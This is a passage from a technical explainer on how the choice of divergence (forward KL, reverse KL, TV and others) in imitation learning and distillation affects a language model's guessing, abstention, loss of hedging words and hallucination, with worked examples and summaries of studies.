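| Divergence from the human | Always fails | Always stacks slowly | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| JS | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| TV | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

For a robot that always does one thing, reverse KL is log(1/p), where p is the human's probability of doing it. That gives log 20 = 3.0 for failing and log 1,000,000 = 13.8 for slow stacking. Forward KL is infinite for every robot because none of them can produce the quick stack. If the robot had a one-in-a-billion chance of stacking quickly, forward KL would be finite, and it would also be lower for failing than for slow stacking. Under either direction, the best robot fails and stacks slowly in the same ratio as the human,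 50,000 to 1, so it fails 99.998 per cent of the time.

TV is more forgiving. It scores constant failure better than constant slow stacking, but any robot that fails at least 5 per cent of the time and stacks slowly at least once in a million trials gets almost exactly the same score as one that always fails. A developer using TV could therefore get a useful robot, but only by luck.

All four measures have this problem because f-divergences ignore resemblance between outcomes, as with "gray" and "grey". For a robot that always does one thing, any f-divergence is

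f(p) + (1 − p) × (cost of missing mass)

and this never rises as p grows. If the human also throws the blocks at the wall once in a million trials, a robot that always throws them gets the same score as one that always stacks slowly. Slow stacking would win only if the human did it more often than failing. A small language model faces similar options when it can copy a short refusal perfectly but not a long, correct answer.

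One defence of imitation is that a good predictor with enough data learns every human behaviour it is able to learn. That doesn't help this robot, because the only behaviour it can learn that the human shows with any frequency is failing. The defence works better for language models, which can give some probability to any text, so forward KL training keeps pushing them towards the long answer. Another fair reply is that the complaint amounts to wishing for a system that safely solves the task, which everyone would prefer to an imitator if it were available, though this leaves open what to do with an imitator that falls short.

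Several changes would reverse this result. The first is to measure the distance between outcomes. Suppose a slow stack is 0.1 away from a quick one, and both are 1 away from a failure. The difference between the human's behaviour and the robot's is then the least probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, weighted by the distance it moves. This difference is 0.95 if the robot always fails, 0.145 if it always stacks slowly and 0.095 if it stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time. Ke and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, such as the earth mover's distance, for future work. Someone still has to decide that speed matters less than success, because the demonstrations don't contain that judgement about the task.

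Using coarser labels builds in the same judgement. If quick and slow stacks both count as "stacked", a robot that stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time and fails 5 per cent of the time matches the human exactly, and every divergence is zero. Ke and colleagues prove that merging outcomes in this way never increases an f-divergence. But merging can hide differences that matter, because a robot that took ten hours to stack would also match.

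Christiano suggests falling back on maximising either the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. A robot rewarded for stacked blocks would never fail on purpose. Imitation was attractive as a safety strategy because a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't. Maximisation gives up this guarantee, but Christiano argues that an imperfect copy has already lost it.

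### Good answers that the demonstrator rarely gives

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a case similar to the stacking robot. A teacher always answers well, but mostly with an answer the student cannot produce. With probability 1/C, the teacher gives a different good answer that the student can produce. Any method that learns only from demonstrations then needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to C. If the robot's demonstrator stacks slowly in one trial in a million, the robot would have to watch about a million trials, on average, to see slow stacking once.

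On-policy training avoids this wait because the student can try an answer and look up the teacher's probability for it. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, this identifies a good answer because wrong answers have zero probability under the teacher. Looking up the human's probabilities would not help the robot, because the human is more likely to fail (log-probability −3.0) than to stack slowly (−13.8).

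Zhang and colleagues turn this difference into a condition. They split the teacher's score for a response, such as its log-probability, into three parts:

score = α × reward + h + (a term that depends only on the prompt)

Here α is a positive number, and h contains all the teacher's preferences that are unrelated to the reward, such as a preference for concise answers. On-policy training produces a good student if differences in h cannot make a poor student score as well as a good one. This can be true because h is small or because the student cannot act on it. For example, a teacher's preference for short proofs does no harm if every student that can solve the problem needs a long proof to do so. For the robot, h includes the human's strong preference for speed, which outweighs the reward for success.

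They illustrate the condition with a teacher that draws points from a two-dimensional bell curve centred at (−2, 2). A point earns a reward when its second coordinate is at least 0. If the student must keep the mean of its first coordinate at 0, the reverse KL fit is centred at (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7 per cent of the time. If the student must keep the means of both coordinates equal, the fit is centred at (0, 0) and earns the reward only half the time. The direction of KL makes no difference here, because for bell curves of the same shape both directions equal half the squared distance between the centres. The difference in reward depends on whether the student's limits force it to match the second coordinate less closely in order to match the first more closely.

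The same applies to full-sized models. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student from two different teachers, each with about 7 billion parameters. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student's accuracy rose from 25.0 per cent to 32.8 per cent with one teacher but only to 27.1 per cent with the other. A large divergence also does not always mean a large loss of accuracy. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it and found, from response lengths alone, that the TV between the two models was at least 0.30, while their accuracy on AIME differed by about 5.5 percentage points.

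If limited capacity is the main reason on-policy distillation beats SFT, its advantage should disappear when the student can match the teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each teacher from the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from elsewhere, but that comparison isolates capacity less well. In the arithmetic puzzle, the outside demonstrations were correct solutions, which can differ from a trained model's responses in ways other than how hard they are to represent.

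### Errors that grow with length

The examples so far treat a whole response as one choice. When a response is split into tokens, error can grow with length, a problem Rohatgi and colleagues study. If the student's model class contains the demonstrator, their bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and demonstrator's distributions over whole responses does not depend on length. With N candidate models and n demonstrations, SFT returns a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is at most log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.05, the bound is 0.0017, so the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can fall by no more than 0.06.

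The guarantee breaks down when no candidate is perfect, because the log loss can charge an enormous amount for a single response. Suppose a developer has to choose between two students that write responses of 1,000 tokens:

- The incomplete student matches the demonstrator except on one response in 10,000, where it gives every token a hundredth of the demonstrator's probability.
- The rambling student writes nonsense a third of the time and otherwise matches the demonstrator.

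The incomplete student has a forward KL of 0.0001 × 1,000 × log 100 = 0.46, while the rambling student's is log 1.5 = 0.41. SFT with unlimited data would therefore select the rambling student, even though the incomplete student is nearly perfect, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.00005 compared with the rambling student's 0.18.

Using reverse KL would lead to the correct choice here, but it has the opposite weakness. A student that writes one very odd response in 10,000 can have a reverse KL of 0.46, worse than the 0.41 of a student that never gives a third of the demonstrator's answers.

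The general result compares the model that training returns with the best one in the class:

(squared distance of the trained model) ≤ C × (smallest squared distance in the class) + sampling error

An ideal method would have an approximation factor C close to 1. For the log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is on the order of H log W for a fixed failure probability, where H is the number of tokens in a response and W is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's and any candidate's probability for a token. As the example suggests, this is also the largest penalty the log loss can give one response. C is unbounded if W is. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can remove the dependence on W by blending a tiny amount of the teacher's distribution into the student's before computing the loss, but the dependence on H remains.

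No loss that sums per-token terms can always prevent the error multiplier C from growing with the response length H. Rohatgi and colleagues' proof covers any learner that chooses its distribution for each position using only the demonstrator's distributions up to that position and its own earlier choices, which includes some on-policy methods. In the problem they construct, C must grow in proportion to H, even though the learner has unlimited data and can read the demonstrator's probabilities. The problem is quite artificial. The student shares no parameters between positions, and the best student's squared distance is 2⁻ᴴ, so the multiplied error is still negligible for any long response. Whether C must also grow with H when the best student's error is a realistic size is an open question.

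A method that evaluates whole responses can do better. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues borrow from statistics, compares candidates in pairs and selects the one whose largest loss to any other candidate is smallest. Each comparison averages a function of the ratio between two candidates' probabilities for a demonstrated response. This function always lies between −1 and 1, so one badly missed response can't outweigh thousands of good ones. Of the two students above, the ρ-estimator would favour the incomplete one by about 0.1 per response on average, and the rare misses would reduce that advantage by only 0.0001. Its approximation factor is constant regardless of response length.

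The method is hard to compute because it must search over all candidates and, for each one, search again for its strongest rival. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring C far below H when learning from samples, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns the response in chunks of K tokens and reduces the factor to H/K, but its running time grows steeply with K. The hardness result does not cover students that can read the teacher's probabilities, so an efficient algorithm may still be possible for distillation.

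### Teachers that make mistakes

Limited capacity is not the only explanation for the success of on-policy methods. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use on-policy distillation when teacher and student share an architecture, and cites reports that it beats SFT there too. The paper proposes that the teacher is noisy. At each token, the teacher follows an ideal policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution with probability η. The student should match the ideal policy rather than the noisy one.

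Noisy demonstrations become much less useful as responses get longer, because a response of H tokens is free of noise with probability (1 − η)ᴴ, where η is the noise rate per token. For 1,000 tokens, that is about one response in 23,000 when η is 1 per cent and one in 2 × 10²² when η is 5 per cent. After an error, the demonstration continues from a context that the ideal policy might never have reached, so it may provide little information about what to do in the contexts that policy would reach. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with length, even if the student is given the exact noise distribution.

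An on-policy student can write its own text and ask the teacher for the next token at every position. Each answer is free of noise with probability 1 − η, regardless of position, and the student's text does not contain the teacher's earlier errors. If the noise is known, a number of responses that grows with the square of their length is enough, with the teacher queried at every position. The proof assumes that the student's class contains the ideal policy, so limited capacity does not explain this advantage.

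The experiments give stronger support for the importance of noise than for standard on-policy distillation. In one, small models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and SFT learned fastest. Sriraman and colleagues then corrupted the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2, and corrupted every token after the first error. SFT and standard on-policy distillation, with either forward or reverse KL, learned nothing. Only their own variant succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy with both KL directions. It differs mainly in that the student generates the training text by taking its most likely token at each step instead of sampling.

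In the other experiment, a student with 270 million parameters learned school mathematics from a teacher with 1 billion. Every on-policy method clearly beat SFT even with the clean teacher, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict for a student this much smaller. For the noisy teacher, the researchers sampled the same model at a temperature of 4, which flattened its token probabilities so much that its accuracy fell from 60 per cent to zero. With this teacher, only the reverse KL version of their variant made any progress. This weakly favours reverse KL, but the result comes from a single task with an extreme form of noise, and Sriraman and colleagues leave the comparison between forward and reverse KL to future work.

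## When the demonstrator knows something the model does not

Extra capacity cannot replace privileged information that the demonstrator has and the student lacks. When asked for the title of a dissertation it has no information about, the student can only guess or answer "I don't know", and the divergence affects how often it does each.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argues that behaviour cloning, the imitation-learning counterpart of SFT, leaves a model overconfident or underconfident about its own knowledge. The argument has five steps:

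1. Behaviour cloning trains the student to give the demonstrator's actions the highest possible likelihood.
2. The demonstrator and the student know different things. A person writing example answers draws on many facts that appear nowhere in the prompt.
3. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on this knowledge. People who know a fact usually state it, and they ask a question or admit ignorance when they don't.
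4. The student learns to ask questions and admit ignorance as often as the demonstrator does, which is too rarely for a student that knows less.
5. For the other questions, the student has to produce a confident statement without the fact behind it. It does this by guessing the fact and writing as if it knew.

The last step follows from basic probability. If z stands for what the demonstrator knows, the best prediction of the response from the prompt alone is

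p(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the possible values of z. Sampling from this distribution is the same as first picking a z at random, according to how likely each one is given the prompt, and then responding exactly as a demonstrator who had observed it would. The guess therefore comes out in the same tone as knowledge. Gao points out that this also makes the failure silent. A developer can try to put every relevant fact into the prompt, but if one is missing, the model fills the gap without comment.

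A student that instead knows more than its demonstrator learns to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can mislead developers about what the model can do. The choice of divergence matters little here, because the student can match the demonstrator exactly by ignoring its extra knowledge.

A gap in ability has the same effect as a gap in information. Suppose a person who is good at mental arithmetic demonstrates when to use a calculator. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though both were given the same sums.

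The second and fourth steps are the easiest to challenge. A developer can remove the mismatch by choosing demonstrations that fit what the student knows. The student also abstains as often as the demonstrator only if the loss makes it do so. Forward KL, which SFT minimises, has this effect, but most other divergences do not.

### Averaging over situations the student cannot tell apart

Suppose the same prompt can arise in several situations, which differ in what the demonstrator knows. Situation i has probability wᵢ, and the demonstrator's distribution in it is pᵢ. The student sees only the prompt, so it needs a single distribution q for all of them. Its average forward KL is

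Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖a) + KL(a‖q), where a(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

The student can change only the last term, which is zero when q equals a. Minimizing forward KL therefore makes the student the plain average of the demonstrator's distributions. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove this for self-distillation, in which teacher and student are the same model but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a worked solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, show that the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the hidden knowledge and the teacher's output, a measure of how much the knowledge changes what the teacher writes.

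For reverse KL, the average loss is

Σ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖g) − log Z, where g(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities in g sum to one. The best student is now g, the normalised geometric mean. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) derives this result for teachers with different hints and notes that a token gets a high probability only if every teacher finds it plausible. Under the arithmetic mean, strong support from one teacher is enough. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) adds that the link between the remaining loss and mutual information holds only for forward KL.

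For the alpha family in the table of divergences, the best student is proportional to the power mean (Σ wᵢ pᵢ^α)^(1/α), which is the arithmetic mean at α = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0.

A small student has the same target distribution as a large one, because in both equations the student's distribution affects only its divergence from a or g. The small student matches that target less closely.

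Averaging can also remove everything a student could learn from a teacher. Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time even though its advice, averaged over what the student cannot see, matches what the student already does. For example, suppose a response passes only if its ten binary digits are all the same. A student that writes random digits passes once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher that can see the last digit of the student's finished response can always pass by copying that digit into every position. But the student cannot see that digit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's advice averages out to choosing each digit at random, as the student already does.

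### A question with four possible answers

This example is a calculation of ideal optima, not an experiment. A question has four possible answers that seem equally likely to the student. The demonstrator knows the right answer and gives it with probability 0.80, each wrong answer with probability 0.01, and "I don't know" with probability 0.17.

Under forward KL, each answer has probability (0.80 + 3 × 0.01)/4 = 0.2075, and "I don't know" stays at 0.17. Under reverse KL, each answer has a geometric mean of (0.80 × 0.01³)^¼ = 0.030. The geometric mean for "I don't know" is 0.17, because its probability is the same in every situation. These five geometric means sum to 0.290, so after normalisation the student abstains 0.17/0.290 = 59 per cent of the time.

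The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more careful demonstrator, which gives each wrong answer with probability 0.001 and abstains with probability 0.197.

| Divergence | What the student becomes | Abstention rate | Rate with a more careful demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Power mean, α = 2 | 10% | 11% |
| Forward KL | Arithmetic mean | 17% | 20% |
| TV | No single optimum | 17% | 20% |
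| JS | No simple formula | 29% | 35% |
| Squared Hellinger | Power mean, α = ½ | 32% | 45% |
| Reverse KL | Geometric mean | 59% | 90% |

The choice of divergence changes how often these students guess, but a quarter of their guesses are right whichever divergence is used.

TV keeps the demonstrator's abstention rate but doesn't determine how the student divides its guesses, because any division gives the same loss as long as each answer's probability stays between 0.01 and 0.80. The student could guess evenly, or it could give the same answer 80 per cent of the time, which would look like firm knowledge to a user who repeated the question.

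Reverse KL favours abstention here only because the demonstrator is fairly likely to say "I don't know" in every situation. It would also favour a vague reply that is true in all four situations, such as "It was about machine learning", if the demonstrator gave it as often. If the demonstrator never abstains, any abstention by the student makes the reverse KL infinite, so the student guesses just as it would under forward KL. If the demonstrator abstains once in a thousand times and gives the right answer more often instead, the reverse KL student abstains 0.8 per cent of the time. This is eight times the demonstrator's rate, but the student still guesses on more than 99 per cent of attempts.

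The result can reverse if the demonstrator is nearly certain of the answer in just one of the four situations. If it says "I don't know" there only once in a million times, the forward KL student abstains 13 per cent of the time and the reverse KL student 6 per cent. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a student with several teachers. Under forward KL, the other teachers cannot cancel an expert's contribution to the probability of the right answer, but under reverse KL, even a teacher with little weight can suppress the right answer by giving it a low enough probability.

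A reverse KL student also abstains more when there are more possible answers. With 100 possible answers instead of four, and the same 3 per cent of errors spread over the 99 wrong ones, it abstains 84 per cent of the time, while a forward KL student still abstains 17 per cent of the time. A dissertation could plausibly have far more than four titles, so an ideal reverse KL student would seldom invent one, provided its demonstrator sometimes admitted ignorance.

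### Why training may not reach the reverse KL optimum

These figures treat a response as a single choice. Training token by token can remove the advantage of reverse KL altogether.

Suppose the demonstrator begins every answer with "The title is" and every abstention with "I". Its distribution over the first word is the same in every situation, 83 per cent "The" and 17 per cent "I", so a student that copies those rates has zero token-level loss at this position. After "The title is", the demonstrator's distribution differs between situations, but the student can no longer abstain, so it picks one of the four titles at random. It therefore abstains 17 per cent of the time, as it does under forward KL.

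A sequence-level loss accounts for the later disagreement. Di and colleagues show that its optimum multiplies each token's geometric mean by a factor that depends on everything that could follow. That factor is 1 after "I", where the rest of the sentence is the same in every situation, and 0.144 after "The title is". This restores the abstention rate of 59 per cent. But most implementations of on-policy distillation drop the part of the gradient that carries this information. Unless the answer begins with the title itself, a student trained with the usual token-level reverse KL may guess about as often as one trained with SFT.

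The same factor can make the student less accurate when the situations agree after a mistake. Di and colleagues combine an expert, given a weight of 0.9, with a teacher that chooses between two tokens at random. The expert picks the correct first token 99 per cent of the time and is then sure how to continue. After the wrong token it also chooses at random, so the two teachers agree only after a mistake. By their formula, the reverse KL student picks the correct first token 98 per cent of the time for responses of one token, 85 per cent for responses of 40 tokens and less than half the time for responses of 68 tokens or more. The forward KL student picks it 94 per cent of the time at every length.

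Di and colleagues' analysis also makes Gao's fifth step precise. When SFT trains on the demonstrator's text, the best student reweights the situations after every token by how likely the text so far is in each one. In the four-answer example, a student that has just named a title puts 96 per cent of its weight on the situation where that title is correct. It then continues as a demonstrator who knew this would, perhaps by describing the dissertation's contents.

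Reverse KL also does little to raise the probability of a response that the student almost never gives. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), which uses distillation to make models forget information, suggests that this may explain why forward KL worked better in its experiments when only the early tokens carried useful guidance. If the student in the four-answer example starts with a one-in-a-million chance of saying "I don't know", the gradient towards abstaining is about 12,000 times larger under forward KL than under reverse KL, even though reverse KL has the higher abstention rate at its optimum. Some SFT on examples of abstention would raise that starting probability, which reverse KL could then amplify.

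### What models learn from unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the forward KL side of this rule on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the separate answers to questions about things it has never encountered, but can still lower its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them. Under SFT, this guess is the average of the responses to the unfamiliar training examples. They therefore expected the model to fall back on it for new unfamiliar questions.

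To measure how familiar each question was to the model, the researchers gave it a few worked examples before fine-tuning and checked how well it answered. They then fine-tuned models on versions of the data that differed only in the labels on the unfamiliar examples. In one version for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often. Both models answered familiar test questions well. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

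Kang and colleagues trained models on three sets of labels for TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on random questions, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. Selective abstention therefore depended on which questions had the "I don't know" labels, not only on how many did.

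The averaging rule predicts all of these results, and they support the main response to Gao's argument. SFT can teach a model to admit ignorance if the demonstrations include such admissions on questions the model can't answer. However, the experiment did not use reverse KL, so it did not test the geometric mean. Kang and colleagues also note that many real questions are partly familiar, and their account does not cover these well.

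Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because an agent with accurate confidence earns more reward. Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the reward. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained. Both choices make sense on a four-way question the model has no information about, since a random guess averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

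Such rewards can also make a model abstain too often. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained with penalties for errors drifts towards abstaining on everything under certain conditions, including that answering every question would lose points on average. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, but its pull fades as the probability of answering falls, because the penalty averages over the trained model's own outputs, as reverse KL does. Che and colleagues show that a penalty averaged over the starting model's outputs would keep pulling the model back. In their experiments, language models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions they could still solve.

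### When a larger model decides what to admit

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested what happens when the demonstrator's knowledge determines where "I don't know" appears. They asked two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to answer TriviaQA questions. For each model they built a training set that gave the correct answer to questions the model had got right and "I don't know" to those it had got wrong. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

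| After five passes over the data | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels based on its own knowledge | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| Labels based on the larger model's knowledge | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

Averaged over evaluations after each of the five passes, the larger model's labels raised wrong answers by 125 per cent and correct answers by 11 per cent, and cut abstentions by 16 per cent. The direction of these changes fits Gao's argument, but the student was not simply guessing more. In the final evaluation it attempted 1,569 more questions and got 861 more right, which is 55 per cent of the increase in attempts. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

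The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. The larger model could answer more questions, so the training set built from its labels had fewer "I don't know" labels, and they were attached to different questions. A control like Kang and colleagues', with equal numbers of these labels, would separate the two effects. The number of wrong answers varied a lot between passes, from 426 to 1,072 with the student's own labels and from 1,134 to 2,150 with the larger model's, although the ranges did not overlap.

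### Counting lost abstentions

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) studied small models trained on the responses of larger ones. The main test was BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. Half its questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer to those is "unknown". Rath compared each distilled model with a control, the same student trained on human-written responses to the same prompts.

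Before distillation, Gemma-2-2B chose "unknown" on 77 per cent of these questions. Afterwards, it named a person in 10 to 15 per cent of the cases where it had previously declined, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the control. Distillation therefore removed somewhat more abstentions than ordinary fine-tuning did. A knowledge gap between teacher and student cannot be the cause, because the questions have no answer for the teacher to know. The cause is probably that the training responses contained almost no abstentions for the student to copy. Both models learned from sampled text through standard SFT, so the comparison is not evidence about the effect of KL direction.

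Much of the study is about how easily such measurements mislead. A model that samples its answers will sometimes give a different answer without any further training. When Rath ran the original models twice with different random seeds, the share of "unknown" answers that turned into stereotyped ones ranged from under 1 per cent to 27 per cent, depending on the model. An evaluation that ignores this noise would wrongly attribute these changes to distillation. A program that accepted the first A, B or C anywhere in the output could also have recorded answers the model never gave, up to 91 per cent of the total for some models.

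Adding examples of abstention to the training data made students with 1.7 billion parameters choose the abstention option almost wherever one appeared. In these examples, which made up 1 to 7 per cent of the data, the answer was the letter of an "unknown" option. On science questions that all had a correct answer, the students chose "Cannot be determined" 63 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent before training. When Rath removed that option, most of them answered as accurately as the original model. Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version didn't teach the students to tell the two apart.

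This qualifies Kang and colleagues' more hopeful result. Their model learned to abstain selectively when trained on labels that covered the whole training set and depended on what the model knew. A few examples in a distinctive format can instead teach a model to respond to the format. How a model treats a listed option may also be a poor guide to its open-ended answers. When Rath asked the BBQ questions without options, only 2 to 3 per cent of the stereotyped answers came from questions on which distillation had removed an "unknown" answer.

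### Losing the words of doubt

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before rechecking a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that self-distillation can remove these words and make a model worse at mathematics.

One study first measured how a hint changes a model's writing. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard problems and counted how often it used ten words of doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

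| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The short final solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with all its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The drop is only partly due to length. The model wrote 4.7 words of doubt per thousand tokens with the full solution, compared with 14 without any help.

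Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. When they instead used 800 correct responses that it had written without seeing the solution, accuracy fell only to 51.0 per cent. Since the answers in both sets were correct, the difference must come from how the model reached them.

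On-policy self-distillation caused similar damage. The student wrote its own solutions, and reverse KL trained it to match, token by token, the predictions of the same model when shown the full solution. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell by about 40 per cent. It fell less when the teacher saw only the short solution. Updating the teacher along with the student made the damage worse, because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

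To check whether the missing words were part of the cause, Kim and colleagues trained another copy with reinforcement learning and penalised it for using any of the ten words. Its responses became shorter and less accurate, though less so than with self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern without a teacher that knew the answers. Four models did worse on AIME after fine-tuning on 800 of their own solutions with expressions of doubt suppressed. One fell from 50 to 30 per cent and another from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent. AIME has only 30 problems, so each decline was between two and six problems.

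Doubt is not always useful. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results in chemistry, where self-distillation shortened responses and improved accuracy. The chemistry questions came in only six types, and the same types appeared in the test. The mathematics training set had 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems were new. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised the training score with responses up to eight times shorter, but accuracy on new problems fell.

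### Does averaging explain the loss of doubt?

The averaging rule explains part of this result. A teacher with a full solution rarely expresses doubt, whatever the solution is, so its average rate of doubt is low under either mean. Suppose it writes "Wait" with probability 0.005 where the unaided student would write it with probability 0.05. If the teacher's other choices are also the same in every situation, both directions of KL train the student towards 0.005. This is Gao's fourth step with "Wait" in place of "I don't know". It also fits the finding that expressions of doubt and accuracy both fell under SFT, which uses forward KL, and under on-policy training with reverse KL.

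The rule also predicts that reverse KL should make "Wait" more common when different hidden solutions call for different next steps, because "Wait" may be the one token that suits them all. If "Wait" replaces "I don't know" in the four-answer example, with a probability of 0.005, and the right step has a probability of 0.965, the reverse KL student would write "Wait" 3.8 per cent of the time. In Kim and colleagues' runs, however, expressions of doubt became much rarer. This may be because a mathematics problem determines its own answer, so the same prompt does not cover several different situations. The student instead lacks the ability to work out the solution, as in Gao's calculator example, and training can change that ability as well as the student's style.

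The form of the hint seems to matter as much as the knowledge in it. The short solution raised the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.78, yet the model still wrote 13.3 words of doubt per thousand tokens. Only a worked path the model could follow removed most of the doubt. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in the KL between a teacher and a student with 1.7 billion parameters. A difference in prompt templates accounted for 55 per cent of the KL, the instructions and layout around the solution for 15 per cent, and the content of the solution for the remaining 30 per cent. A student trained to close the whole gap therefore learns mostly format.

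In the same study, the hidden solution helped mainly on attempts that had failed. Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's attempts partway through and let the model continue them with and without the solution. For attempts that had failed, the model reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time with the solution and 37 per cent without it. For attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. In standard self-distillation, about 72 per cent of the updates came from attempts without a correct answer, where the teacher relied most on what the student could not see. Training only on successful attempts raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points over the standard method, depending on the size of the model.

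None of these experiments compares forward and reverse KL while holding everything else fixed. Zucchet and Linderman did so for self-distillation on chemistry questions, though they measured entropy and not words of doubt. Entropy fell steadily as they moved from forward towards reverse KL, and with reverse KL it collapsed even though the teacher was updated only slowly. A teacher that has seen the answer already has low entropy, reverse KL lowers the student's entropy further, and the next teacher is based on that student. With JS, midway between the two directions, entropy held steady under the same slow updates but collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. The direction of KL can therefore make the loss of variety much worse, even though doubt can disappear under either direction.

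Several remedies change the teacher rather than the divergence. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) adjusts the teacher's internal activations during training so that it refers less to the hidden solution and keeps reconsidering its steps. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a method that estimates and subtracts the part of the teacher's advice that comes from knowing the answer. This kept the student's expressions of uncertainty stable. Another method gives the teacher criteria for a good answer instead of a solution, so it can approve several lines of reasoning. The review reports that entropy then rises even under forward KL.

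## Hallucination

Missing knowledge leads a student to guess, but critics of forward KL say that the objective also encourages false statements when the student is too small to match its demonstrator. Such a student must misplace some of its probability, and forward KL penalizes it only lightly for putting that probability on text the demonstrator would never write.

### How probability leaks

Forward KL's penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for one of the demonstrator's outputs approaches zero, but it penalises excess probability only weakly. A student with limited capacity therefore gives some probability to outputs that fall between the demonstrator's, just as the single bell curve fitted to two peaks covers the gap between them.

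Suppose the demonstrator assigns a set of tokens a combined probability of one in a million at each step. The table gives the penalty per step for a student that uses these tokens more often but is otherwise accurate.

| Student's probability for these tokens | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.06 |

Even a small chance of producing an odd token adds up over a long response. If the chance is 0.1 per cent per token, the probability of at least one odd token in 500 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. In 1,000 tokens it is 63 per cent. This calculation assumes a constant rate, but exposure bias can raise the rate after the first odd token.

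The forward KL for this student is only 0.5 over the whole 500-token response. It is almost the same, 0.49, for a student that never leaks but gives one response with a probability of one in a million when the demonstrator gives it 5 per cent of the time. The reverse KL is about 3 for the leaking student and 0.05 for the other.

### Are the leaked tokens false?

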